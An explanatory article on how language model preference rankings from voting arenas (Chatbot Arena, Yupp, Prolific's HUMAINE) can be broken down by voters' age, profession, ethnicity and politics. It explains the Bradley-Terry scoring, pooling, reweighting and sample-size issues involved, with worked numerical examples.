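# Using user profiles such as age, profession and education to study how preferences for language model answers vary across groups

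## What is compared when users' profiles are linked to their votes?

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes replies to what people type. Many requests have no single right reply. For example, two summaries of the same report can both be accurate while one is shorter or better organised. Developers therefore show people two replies to the same request, written by different models, and ask which one they prefer. Each choice is a *vote*. A single vote provides very little information, but many votes together can be used to rank the models, and several websites publish such rankings.

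Most of those rankings treat voters as interchangeable. Some services also hold facts about their voters, called *profile attributes*, such as age band, profession or highest level of education. Linking these to votes lets an analyst check whether teachers and programmers, or people in their twenties and people in their sixties, rank models in the same order. If they do, one ranking can serve everybody; otherwise, the published ranking is an average over people who want different things and will mislead some of them.

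### How the voting works

Websites that collect these votes are called arenas. *compar:IA* (2026) describes one run by the French government. A user types a request on any subject. The site offers suggestions, but fewer than 6% of requests use them. Two models reply, and the site shows their replies side by side without naming the models. The user can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, or vote on the conversation as a whole. The site reveals the models' names only after the user has given feedback.

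Hiding the models' names makes it hard for people to vote based on their opinion of a company rather than the answer, for example because they already pay for its chatbot or dislike its owner. This matters even more when votes are linked to profiles, because brand loyalty could itself vary with age or profession. If the names were visible, an analyst would then mistake a difference in attitudes to companies for a difference in taste in answers.

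Many arenas also accept a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a released collection of 128,287 items covering 53 models, in which a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It also notes that the same request is almost never put to more than one pair of models. Voters write their own requests and then judge the answers. This makes the votes resemble ordinary use, but it also makes groups harder to compare, since two groups will hardly ever have judged the same pair of answers.

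The best-known site of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena says it has published rankings of hundreds of models in dozens of categories, and that academic researchers, AI labs and news outlets cite them. Such rankings help people decide which model to use or pay for, and help labs judge whether a new version improves on the last.

Labs can also train chatbots directly on the votes. a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp*, a venture fund's explanation of why it backed one voting site, names two techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a lab trains one program to predict which of two answers people will choose, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well on that predictor. In direct preference optimisation, the lab adjusts the chatbot using the chosen and rejected answers, without a predictor. Who the voters were matters because both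 techniques build their preferences into a product that many other people use, most of whom never voted.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins is not enough to rank models, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each language model a single strength score. Write *a* for the score of model A and *b* for the score of model B. Then

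P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose that A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. The gap is 0.5, exp(-0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62. So A should win about 62 of every 100 votes between them. With a gap of zero each side wins half the time; with a gap of 1 the stronger model wins 73%, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%.

A program uses the formula to find the scores that would make the actual votes most probable. The basic formula does not allow for ties, so a simple approach is to count each tie as half a win for each side.

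The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Because each model gets just one score, the scores also determine the predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1 and is predicted to win 73% of the time. The formula therefore cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

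According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Chatbot Arena implemented the Bradley-Terry rating system in December 2023. The article describes a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of the votes from two crowdsourced datasets and checked the resulting rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Uneven numbers could also be a problem when votes are split by profile, because a site can balance its comparisons across all users while its retired users, for example, have seen one model 500 times and another 20 times.

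Models several places apart in a ranking can win nearly equal shares of the votes between them. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the code behind the site's rankings, includes a sample table of models from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 has 1079 points, with an uncertainty interval of 1073 to 1086, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, six places below it, has 1061. If these points follow the usual convention, borrowed from chess, a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. On that scale, o3's 18-point lead means it would win about 53% of the votes between the two, a difference most people would struggle to notice.

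### Voting differently and ranking differently

When two groups of people vote on the same models, their votes can differ in ways unrelated to which models they prefer.

If a site asked for marks out of ten, one group might mark every answer more strictly, and an analyst could mistake this for a dislike of every model. Pairwise votes remove this problem because a strict judge still has to pick one of the two answers. In the formula, lowering every score by the same amount leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

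Some people call a tie whenever two answers are close, and others always pick a winner. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, found that people differ in this decisiveness and that the habit recurs in the same person across unrelated comparisons. A group with many hesitant voters will produce results closer to fifty-fifty for every pair, as will a group with many careless voters who click at random.

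The figures below compare both with a group that really favours a different model. They are invented, and cover three models X, Y and Z with overall scores of 0.5, 0 and -0.5.

| Who is voting | Scores of X, Y, Z | X beats Y | X beats Z | Y beats Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.5, 0, -0.5 | 62% | 73% | 62% | X, Y, Z |
| A hesitant group | 0.25, 0, -0.25 | 56% | 62% | 56% | X, Y, Z |
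| A group that favours Y | 0.1, 0.4, -0.5 | 43% | 65% | 71% | Y, X, Z |

The hesitant group differs from users as a whole on every pair but agrees with them about which model is better, so a single ranking suits it well. The same ranking would serve the group that favours Y poorly, because its members would be sent to X.

A *group effect* is the amount by which a model's score in one group differs from its score among all users, with both sets of scores centred on the same average. For the group that favours Y, the effect is +0.4 for Y, -0.4 for X and 0 for Z. Subtraction alone would also give differences for the hesitant group (-0.25 for X, +0.25 for Z), but these only shrink the overall scores towards zero. An analyst therefore has to account for decisiveness first, then count as a group effect only the remaining difference that raises some models relative to others.

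A group effect that is large enough to change the models' order produces a *rank shift*, the number of places a model moves between the overall ranking and the group's. Rank shifts often reflect only small differences in preference. In the sample table, if o3 lost 13 points in some group while the other models' scores stayed the same, it would fall five places, but its chance of beating a model that had been its exact equal would drop only from 50% to about 48%. When scores are this close, "fifth among all users, tenth among the over-55s" can describe a difference that hardly anyone in either group would notice. A reader therefore needs the gap in scores to judge how much a rank shift matters.

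It is just as easy to miss a real difference between groups. Suppose that four-fifths of users choose A over B 80% of the time, and the remaining fifth choose B over A 80% of the time. When all votes are combined, A has a 68% win rate. That figure doesn't show that one user in five belongs to a group with the opposite preference, or that the group's preference is as strong as the majority's. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual method of giving each model one quality score can systematically misrepresent users who favour different behaviour. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to propose rankings meant to remain stable when the users are a mixed population.

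People could disagree sharply about answers along lines other than age or profession, including ones that no sign-up form asks about. Profile attributes are a convenient way to look for such divisions because the data has already been collected. If a group difference appears, it describes how people voted but doesn't explain why. For example, lawyers might favour a model because of their taste in prose, or because they ask it about law.

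### Four ways of knowing who voted

An anonymous arena can publish separate rankings for programming and creative writing because it has the text of users' requests. It can't do the same for groups of voters, such as nurses, because it has no record of who belongs to them. Prolific criticizes Chatbot Arena for relying on unverified participants without demographic controls. Prolific has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells an alternative, but the criticism is hard to fault on the lack of demographic data.

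Yupp, a commercial voting site that operated from 2025 to 2026, had its users fill in a short profile when they signed up. This method costs little and can include everyone who joins. Because each person has an account, the site can also link votes they cast weeks apart. The form can cover anything users are willing to answer, which in practice means a handful of questions. The answers are self-reported, so the site cannot verify that someone who ticked "surgeon" is one. It also collects no profile information about people who skip the form or never visit.

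Some studies recruit voters from a research panel, which already has data on its members, so researchers can choose whom to invite. For an early ranking, Prolific recruited 514 people to match the US population and recorded their political affiliation, age bracket, sex, ethnicity, education and urbanicity (whether they live in a city, a suburb or the countryside). Prolific's later project, *HUMAINE*, built its pool around 22 demographic groups in the US and UK. Choosing participants this way ensures enough voters from small groups, but the setting is somewhat less realistic. Participants take part because a study pays them, and in the 514-person study each completed six tasks, whereas visitors to an arena bring their own problems. The sample also excludes people who never join panels, and matching the population on six attributes does not guarantee a match on others.

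A user's profile can be taken from a résumé, as Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, did for its ranking, SEAL Showdown. The methods appendix of the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* treats users' education level as something to classify, alongside the task, topic and difficulty of each request. A résumé gives more detail than a sign-up form would ask for, including the degree, subject, employers and years in each job. People also write it for a purpose unrelated to the vote. But it seldom mentions politics or ethnicity, age has to be inferred, and sorting free text into categories can introduce errors. Relying on résumés also limits the voters to people who had a reason to provide one.

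**A research survey** can collect people's judgements of model answers along with a questionnaire about themselves, as the academic dataset PRISM does. Besides demographics, a survey can ask how often people use chatbots and what they think a good one should do. Of the sources on this list, only a survey could test whether such opinions predict votes better than age does. However, surveys are slow and expensive, and they capture people and models at one moment. LMArena's released code includes an example analysis of voter patterns in PRISM, so the tools for analysing anonymous votes can be applied to votes with profiles without much trouble.

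These sources measure different things even when they share a label. "Education" might be a box ticked on a form or a doctorate listed on a résumé. If two studies disagree about whether education matters, the reason could be that they measured education differently, rather than that the people they studied differed.

### Yupp, a ranking with a sign-up form

Yupp is a full-scale example of the sign-up method and of the many obstacles to using it. The company launched on 13 June 2025 with $33 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). It gave people free access to more than 500 models, and later more than 800. In return, users compared two or more answers, picked one and said why. Their choices fed a public ranking, the VIBE (Vibe Intelligence Benchmark) leaderboard.

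It also paid users for their feedback. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, each round of feedback earned a digital scratch card, usually worth up to 250 credits, and 1,000 credits were worth a dollar. Prompts cost credits, and payouts were capped at $10 a day and $50 a month. The reviewer made $6 in about half an hour and noticed that ticking more reasons for a choice seemed to earn more money. The payments attract votes, but they may also attract people who choose answers carelessly just to earn scratch cards. A group with a larger share of these people would resemble the hesitant group in the table above.

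Make Tech Easier's *Yupp try AI models for free*, a walkthrough for new users, describes signing in with a Google account, which gave Yupp the user's email address, name and picture. After users entered their first prompt, Yupp asked them to fill out a short profile for "a more personalized experience". The walkthrough does not list the profile questions, but Yupp must have had users' ages in some form, because Tom's Guide mentions an upcoming leaderboard that would rank models by category and age group. That leaderboard would have let visitors look up the favourite model of people roughly their own age, which an anonymous arena could not offer.

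Two features of the design would have complicated any such comparison. After the first prompt, users could choose the models themselves. Users who did so knew which models they were comparing, which weakens the protection that hidden names give. Users could also ask for extra answers from models that Yupp suggested based on both their prompt and their profile, so the profile influenced which models they saw. If the site tended to suggest different models to students and to accountants, their votes would cover different pairings. Bradley-Terry can handle some of this, but the numbers of comparisons become uneven, and the method was unreliable under that condition in the Michigan test.

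Yupp seems to have made little public about how preferences vary across groups. Bankless' *Yupp a refreshing take on train to earn* lists ranking categories such as image generation, speed, reasoning ability and best open models, all of which concern the models or the task. The University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025) reports that Yupp's early evaluations of several new models revealed a strong preference for speed among users in general. Votes can therefore reflect how fast an answer arrived as well as what it said. This result doesn't show whether younger users value speed more than older ones, a question the profiles could have helped answer.

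Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than ten months after launch. Nico writes in *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter post on why the company failed, that Yupp had signed up 1.3 million users and was collecting millions of preferences a month. But an analysis of groups would depend on how many people filled in a profile and then voted often enough to be useful, and that number could be far smaller.

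Some AI labs were paying customers, but they did not bring in enough business. In a statement reproduced by Infinity Compliance, co-founder and chief executive Pankaj Gupta blamed a changing market and above all the move to agents, which are models that use tools and memory to carry out whole tasks. Choosing between two written answers matters less when the product is a finished piece of work. Nico adds that labs had been shifting their spending from broad consumer feedback to specialists, including people with doctorates. On that account, labs wanted a judge's education and profession as proof of competence, and had less use for a large crowd whose members had described themselves on a form.

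## How is a group's preference estimated from its votes?

### A separate ranking for each group

The simplest method is to fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group's votes. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2009) describes this as common practice in psychology, where researchers have fitted one set of scores for younger participants and another for older ones. This method needs no assumption about how the groups resemble each other, and its results are easy to read.

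Each group's ranking rests on only a fraction of the votes. If a small group has compared a language model only four times, the model may have won all four, and the fitting program will then push its score towards infinity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the same problem with unbeaten players in sports tournaments, along with two corrections that keep the score finite. Even with these corrections, the order of the models can still be mostly luck because the group has cast so few votes.

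*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) treats each person as a group of one, ranking the models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the personal Bradley-Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. For 57% of users, the personal ranking matched the overall one no better than a random order would. The paper concludes that many people have fundamentally different preferences. But someone with ordinary tastes would produce the same result if they had cast too few votes to rank the models reliably. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 under Elo, the chess rating system, which moves a score only a little after each result. Because changing the formula makes that much difference, sparse data probably explain much of the finding.

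Analysts usually measure the uncertainty in a ranking by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refit the scores to see how much they vary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the resulting intervals to assign ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. This method works well within a single ranking, but it can mislead when a large group is compared with a small one. The small group has fewer votes, so its intervals are wider and overlap more, which moves models up the ranking. With few enough votes, every model ranks first. A model could therefore rank eighth among all users and third among lawyers even though lawyers like it no better than anyone else does.

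Two groups can also produce the same ranking while disagreeing on many individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reanalyses 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Under one way of combining their judgements, the experts' verdict reversed the crowd's on 29.8% of the comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the order. Whether two groups' rankings match therefore depends partly on how many models are ranked.

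### One statistical model with terms for each group

Instead of splitting the votes, an analyst can fit them all at once. Each language model keeps an overall score and gets an extra term for each group. For a voter in group *g*, the gap that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

(a - b) + (a_g - b_g)

where a_g and b_g are the group effects for models A and B. With one profile attribute and no other terms, this gives exactly the same scores as separate rankings would. Its advantages are that the analyst can test whether the group terms are needed, use several attributes together, and include terms that all groups share. An example of a shared term is *style control*, which adds features such as answer length and formatting so that they don't count as model strength.

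A user's attribute can only be included through its effects on the scores of particular language models. Cattelan points out that a judge's age can't be a term of its own, because it would add the same amount to both sides and cancel out. Cattelan illustrates this with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to the choices of 303 students in Vienna between pairs of European universities for a semester abroad. Knowing Italian added 1.00 to Milan's score and knowing French added 0.65 to Paris's, while knowing English added only 0.14 to London's. For a management student who knew both English and French, the fitted chances were 46% for London, 41% for Paris and 13% for no preference. For a similar student of another subject, they were 55% for London, 33% for Paris and 12% for no preference.

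The *likelihood-ratio test* checks whether group terms improve the fit by more than luck would. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted statistical model assigns to the votes people actually cast. The analyst fits the votes with and without the group terms and calculates

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with group terms - log-likelihood without them)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B among younger users and 45 of 100 among older users. The best fit without group terms gives A a 52.5% chance of winning in both groups, while the best fit with them gives 60% and 45%. The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) comparing the two fits is 4.53. Extra terms never worsen the fit, so LR tends to be above zero even when the groups have identical preferences. In that case, with one extra term, LR exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the difference here is significant at the usual 5% level.

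The threshold rises with the number of extra terms, because the average LR under chance equals that number. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to SEAL Showdown and reported an LR of 392.62 for 209 extra terms, when chance would give about 209, plus or minus 20. Twelve professions and 20 models would produce 209 extra terms (11 × 19), since one profession and one model serve as reference points.

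A single test of this kind covers every group and model at once, but it doesn't identify which ones differ or show whether the difference is large. With 20,000 votes in each group, a win rate of 51% in one and 50% in the other would pass the test. It also can't separate a difference in taste from a difference in what people ask about, unless the fit includes terms for the topic. The threshold is an approximation that works best when every term is based on many votes. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists tests for models with covariates (added explanatory variables) as largely undeveloped.

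### HUMAINE's model and partial pooling

Small groups often show large effects by luck. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by estimating all the group effects together and pulling each one towards zero, more strongly when it rests on few votes. In the simplest case, the analyst multiplies the raw effect by

spread² / (spread² + error²)

where "spread" is how much groups typically differ and "error" is the uncertainty in this group's effect. Suppose the spread is 0.1 and a small group shows an effect of +0.30 with an error of 0.20. The multiplier is 0.2, so the estimate falls to +0.06. For a larger group with the same raw effect and an error of 0.05, the multiplier is 0.8 and the estimate is +0.24. Separate rankings amount to using a multiplier of 1 for every group, and a single ranking for everybody to using 0.

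*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how Prolific's HUMAINE project estimates groups' preferences among 28 language models from votes. The project uses a hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. "Davidson" refers to a term for ties, "hierarchical" to the pooling, and "Bayesian" to starting with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrowing it with the votes.

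Each of the 28 language models has a baseline skill, θ, and these skills sum to zero. Participants also judged four narrower qualities, such as communication style, and each model has a separate skill for each quality.

The formula then adds adjustments to each model's baseline skill for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. For a Hispanic Democrat under 35, it adds the model's adjustments for those three groups. If someone gave two ethnicities, it uses the average of the two adjustments, and if an attribute is missing, it adds nothing. The three adjustments are multiplied by 1/√3, about 0.58, so that together they have roughly the same influence as one attribute alone. The voter's gap between models A and B, written η, is the difference in baseline skill plus the difference in scaled adjustments.

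The gap determines the chance of each outcome:

P(A wins) = exp(η)/Z

P(tie) = ν/Z

P(B wins) = exp(-η)/Z

where Z = exp(η) + exp(-η) + ν, so that the three chances add up to 1, and ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.2, two equally good models tie 9% of the time. Because η appears with a plus sign for one side and a minus sign for the other, a gap counts for twice as much as in the basic Bradley-Terry formula. Without ties, a gap of 0.5 means that A wins 73% of votes here, compared with 62% there, so readers can't directly compare scores from the two systems.

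HUMAINE uses a separate ν for each quality but the same ν for every group. In these data, however, ties on the overall winner rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. With a shared ν, the formula can only produce the extra ties by making the gaps between models smaller. Some of the age adjustments may therefore reflect how readily older people call a tie rather than which models they like.

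The pooling depends on a scale, τ, that the program estimates from the votes for each attribute. The more consistently the age groups differ, the larger τ for age becomes, and the larger the age adjustments can be. The analysts start by assuming that τ is small, about 0.08 on average. After scaling, an adjustment of that size would raise a model's chance against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 52%. HUMAINE therefore reports large group effects only where the votes provide strong enough evidence to outweigh that assumption. But all 28 models share one τ per attribute, so the formula would tend to understate a single model's unusual appeal to young people.

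### Reweighting to a population

For each attribute, the baseline skill gives every group equal weight, whatever its real size. *Post-stratification* instead weights each group by its share of a target population. HUMAINE multiplies a model's adjustment for each age group by that group's share and adds up the results. It does the same for ethnicity and politics, then adds the scaled total to the baseline. Petrova and colleagues call the shares census data, but neither the US nor the UK census asks about party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

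Reweighting can change which model ranks first. In this invented example, A leads B by 0.1 at baseline, and the adjustment to that gap is +0.4 for younger users and -0.4 for older users. The example sets ν to 0.2 and omits the 1/√3 scaling. The adjustments are deliberately much larger than would be likely under HUMAINE's starting assumption.

| Voters | Average gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
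| Younger | +0.50 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Older | -0.30 | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| Sample, 70% younger | +0.26 | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Population, 30% younger | -0.06 | 43% | 9% | 49% |

A site with mostly young visitors would rank A first, even though the population it is meant to describe prefers B. Collecting more votes from the same visitors would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Post-stratification fixes this if the site has its visitors' ages and the older people who do visit vote like those who don't.

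In the table, averaging the gaps and counting the votes give the same winner, but they don't always. Suppose three-quarters of users slightly prefer A, with a gap of +1 on the basic Bradley-Terry scale, and the rest strongly prefer B, with a gap of -4. A wins 55% of the votes, yet the average gap is -0.25, in B's favour. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that when each person votes only once, even an unlimited number of voters reveals only the average chance of winning, not how strongly different people feel. HUMAINE averages gaps rather than votes, but it can only do so across groups, because its formula treats everyone with the same age group, ethnicity and politics as having the same preferences.

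### Combinations of attributes

Adding up separate adjustments assumes that each attribute has the same effect whatever the others are. If older users and lawyers each mark a model down by 0.1, and gender makes no difference, the predicted adjustment for older women who are lawyers is -0.2. Their actual adjustment might be +0.5. An additive formula cannot represent that, and such a small group would barely affect the averages for older people, women or lawyers.

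*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) looked for such combinations in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The researchers compared seven pooled statistical models, some with separate effects for each attribute and others with combined effects. Race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but only 10 of the 252 raters were Indigenous, so splitting them by education leaves only a few people in each group.

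HUMAINE would have the same shortage. Its age, ethnic and political groups form 36 combinations in the US and 60 in the UK. If its 23,404 participants were spread evenly, each combination would have about 244 people to judge 28 models.

Alternatively, the combinations of attributes that matter can be found with *Bradley-Terry trees*, a method developed by Strobl and colleagues. The method fits one set of scores to everyone's votes, then tests whether the scores vary with each attribute. If any test is statistically significant, it splits people on the attribute with the strongest evidence and repeats the process within each group. It stops when no test is significant or the groups become too small.

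On the Vienna data, the tree first separated students who knew Italian from those who didn't. Students who knew both Italian and Spanish put Barcelona well ahead of London, while those who knew Italian but not Spanish put London first and Milan second. The tree split students who knew French but not Italian by subject, with commerce students preferring Paris and the others preferring London. The program found these combinations without anyone specifying them in advance.

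Fitting a tree can also determine where to divide a numerical attribute. In another study, 192 people aged 15 to 77 judged the attractiveness of contestants on a television modelling show, and the program split them at age 52. A site that grouped its users as "under 35", "35 to 54" and "55 and over" could not have found that boundary.

Estimates for the small groups at the ends of the branches may be unreliable. The Barcelona result comes from eight students, in an analysis that allowed groups as small as five. Cattelan's review warns that in large datasets, trees can keep splitting on accidental patterns unless the analyst sets a strict significance level and a sensible minimum group size. Researchers still use the method occasionally. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), which calls it a niche alternative, applies it to groups of datasets rather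 than people.

### How many votes are enough

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two groups differ by 5 percentage points in how often they choose A over B. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For win rates near 50%, the number of votes needed in each group is about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

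That many votes are needed for a single pair of models. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, and each of its 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 5 to 7 per pair. Meeting the same standard for every pair would take nearly 600,000 votes from each group.

Estimating a model's score takes fewer votes per pair than estimating the preference between two particular models, because every comparison that involves the model provides information about its score. Each model appeared in an average of 132 to 188 comparisons per group, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 7 to 9 percentage points. An analyst could therefore detect that a group strongly favours a model, but not the smaller differences between neighbours in a ranking. HUMAINE also chose pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, which uses votes more efficiently but leaves some pairs with even fewer votes.

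Pooling reduces the error by using other groups' votes, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If a pooled analysis shows little difference between groups, the groups may be alike, or there may have been too few votes to detect a difference. Uncertainty intervals help to distinguish these cases, because an interval around zero is evidence that a group effect is small only if it is narrow.

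Searching through many groups can turn up false differences. Testing 28 models in each of 22 groups makes 616 tests. If no group differed from the rest on any model, about 31 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. A report that mentioned only the most striking results could present many of these chance findings as real differences.

The simplest remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, giving about 0.008% here. This makes real differences harder to detect. Detecting a 5-point difference on one pair would require about 4,570 votes per group instead of 1,570. A less severe approach is to correct within families of related tests, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena compar:IA, does with its five main formatting features. Partial pooling also helps because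 it shrinks extreme estimates that arise by chance and would otherwise look like real differences.

### Several votes from one person

All of these calculations assume that votes are independent, as if a different person had cast each one. But many people vote more than once, and someone who likes brief answers in one comparison will probably like them in the next. Ten votes from one person therefore provide less information about their age group than one vote each from ten people in that group.

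HUMAINE let people take part once for each group they belonged to, and again in later rounds. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, 9,681 of the 23,707 participants had made at least two comparisons by June 2026, and 2,386 had made five or more. Their judging habits recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Repeated voting is also common on SEAL Showdown, but Scale AI reports that people with fewer than 20 votes account for 95.3% of all voting.

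*Clustered standard errors* widen the uncertainty according to how similar each person's votes are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for test questions that come in related groups, and the same calculation works for votes grouped by voter. Suppose 200 people cast five votes each, and the correlation between any two votes by the same person is 0.3. Their 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 455 independent votes, because 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 455. The standard error of a win rate near 50% rises from 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points. If each person's five votes were identical, the 1,000 votes would carry only as much information as 200 independent ones. Survey researchers routinely use this correction. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, most respondents rated eight scenarios each, and the analysis clusters the errors by respondent.

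Adding a *random effect* for each person accounts for individual taste in the statistical model. In a version that Cattelan credits to the statistician Ulf Böckenholt, the score a person gives an item is the overall score, plus the effects of their attributes, plus a personal deviation. Fitting the model includes estimating how large these deviations tend to be. This keeps the tastes of a few very active nurses from being mistaken for those of nurses in general. Such models are harder to fit, but the free package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes a method for random effects. HUMAINE's published formula has no term for the individual, so its intervals for group effects are probably too narrow.

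Bootstrapping and the likelihood-ratio test also need to account for votes that come from the same person. *What Wins a Vote?* resamples individual votes, which treats them as independent. Resampling people instead would keep each person's votes together. For the likelihood-ratio test, an analyst can repeatedly shuffle the profiles among the voters, refit the model, and record LR. This shows how large LR gets when profiles are unrelated to votes, without assuming that the votes are independent.

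All of these remedies require knowing which votes came from the same person. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats each vote as coming from a separate user because its Arena data contain no voter identities.

Aiyer and Shao prove that an analyst can rank models by average strength of preference, which single votes can't reveal, if people compare the same two models on the same task several times. The number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the gaps between models get smaller. Ordinary arena use doesn't supply these repeats. A January 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average.

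## How much do preferences differ by age, ethnicity and politics?

Prolific built HUMAINE to answer this question, and its votes are the main evidence on all three attributes. In the version that Petrova and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, 23,404 people compared 28 language models. Their preferences differed most by age. Differences between ethnic and political groups were smaller, and some or all of them may be due to chance. Even age probably changes how often people choose a typical model by only a few percentage points.

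### How HUMAINE collected its votes

Prolific recruited participants living in the US or the UK into 22 groups. Each country had three age groups (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups. The US had three political groups (Democrats, Republicans and independents), and the UK had five (supporters of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK). Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that usually took about 15 minutes.

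Each participant picked a topic and wrote messages that the site sent to two unnamed models, showing both replies. Conversations had to last at least three rounds, and the typical one lasted six. Participants then chose a winner or called a tie on four qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. In a fifth judgement, they chose the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues collected 119,890 judgements from about 24,000 comparisons. An automated monitor warned people who sent single words or kept pasting the same text, and Prolific removed those who got three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

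Both models receive the same messages, so neither can win by getting a clearer follow-up question, but this makes the conversation slightly artificial. If one model asks how many people are coming to dinner while the other gives a recipe right away, the reply "six" makes sense only as an answer to the first. Models that ask questions may therefore do better or worse here than in ordinary use.

### What moved and what stayed the same

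Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came second. A close group followed, including Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, and two versions of xAI's Grok. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Petrova and colleagues found that ranks shifted up or down by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

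Magistral is their clearest example of a difference by age. People aged 18 to 34 ranked it 1st in the US and 2nd in the UK, while those aged 55 and over ranked it 5th and 10th. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people than younger people, and came first among the older group in both countries.

Younger people may like Magistral because they give more weight to how a conversation flows. Among all participants, it ranked 2nd for adapting smoothly to the conversation, but 7th for task performance and 12th for trust. Younger people could also like its tone or the length of its answers, and the rankings can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing the five judgements within each age group would be a first step towards doing so.

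The groups also agreed on a good deal. Older Americans still ranked Magistral, the favourite of the young, 5th out of 28. When Prolific released its first results, covering 27 models, it said the demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. In TechRadar's *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*, Petrova attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's win to its consistency across groups and qualities. Someone choosing one of these models for people of all ages could have picked it without serving any age group badly.

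### How much is a place worth?

Petrova and colleagues present rank shifts as easier to interpret than the scale their statistical model estimates for each attribute. But whether a shift of 2.8 places is large depends on how far apart the language models' win rates are.

*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports later results from the same leaderboard. It gives estimated win rates between several OpenAI models in July 2026, when the leaderboard had 54 models. Terra, Luna and Sol are three versions of GPT-5.6.

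| Higher-placed model | Lower-placed model | Places apart | Votes won by the higher-placed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) | Terra (27th) | 16 | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) | Luna (36th) | 25 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) | Sol (38th) | 27 | 67% |
| Terra (27th) | Luna (36th) | 9 | 57% |
| Terra (27th) | Sol (38th) | 11 | 61% |

On these figures, one place in the ranking corresponds to between 0.4 and 1 percentage point. If the 28 models in the original study covered a similar range, they would have been about twice as far apart, so one place would correspond to roughly 1.2 points and a shift of 2.8 places to 3 or 4 points. A model that normally split the votes evenly with a rival would then win 53% or 54% of them in a group that liked it unusually well, a difference few users would notice.

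Some individual differences could be larger. At 1.2 points per place, Magistral's eight-place drop between the youngest and oldest British participants would equal nearly 10 points. That is probably too high, because Magistral was among the models with similar scores.

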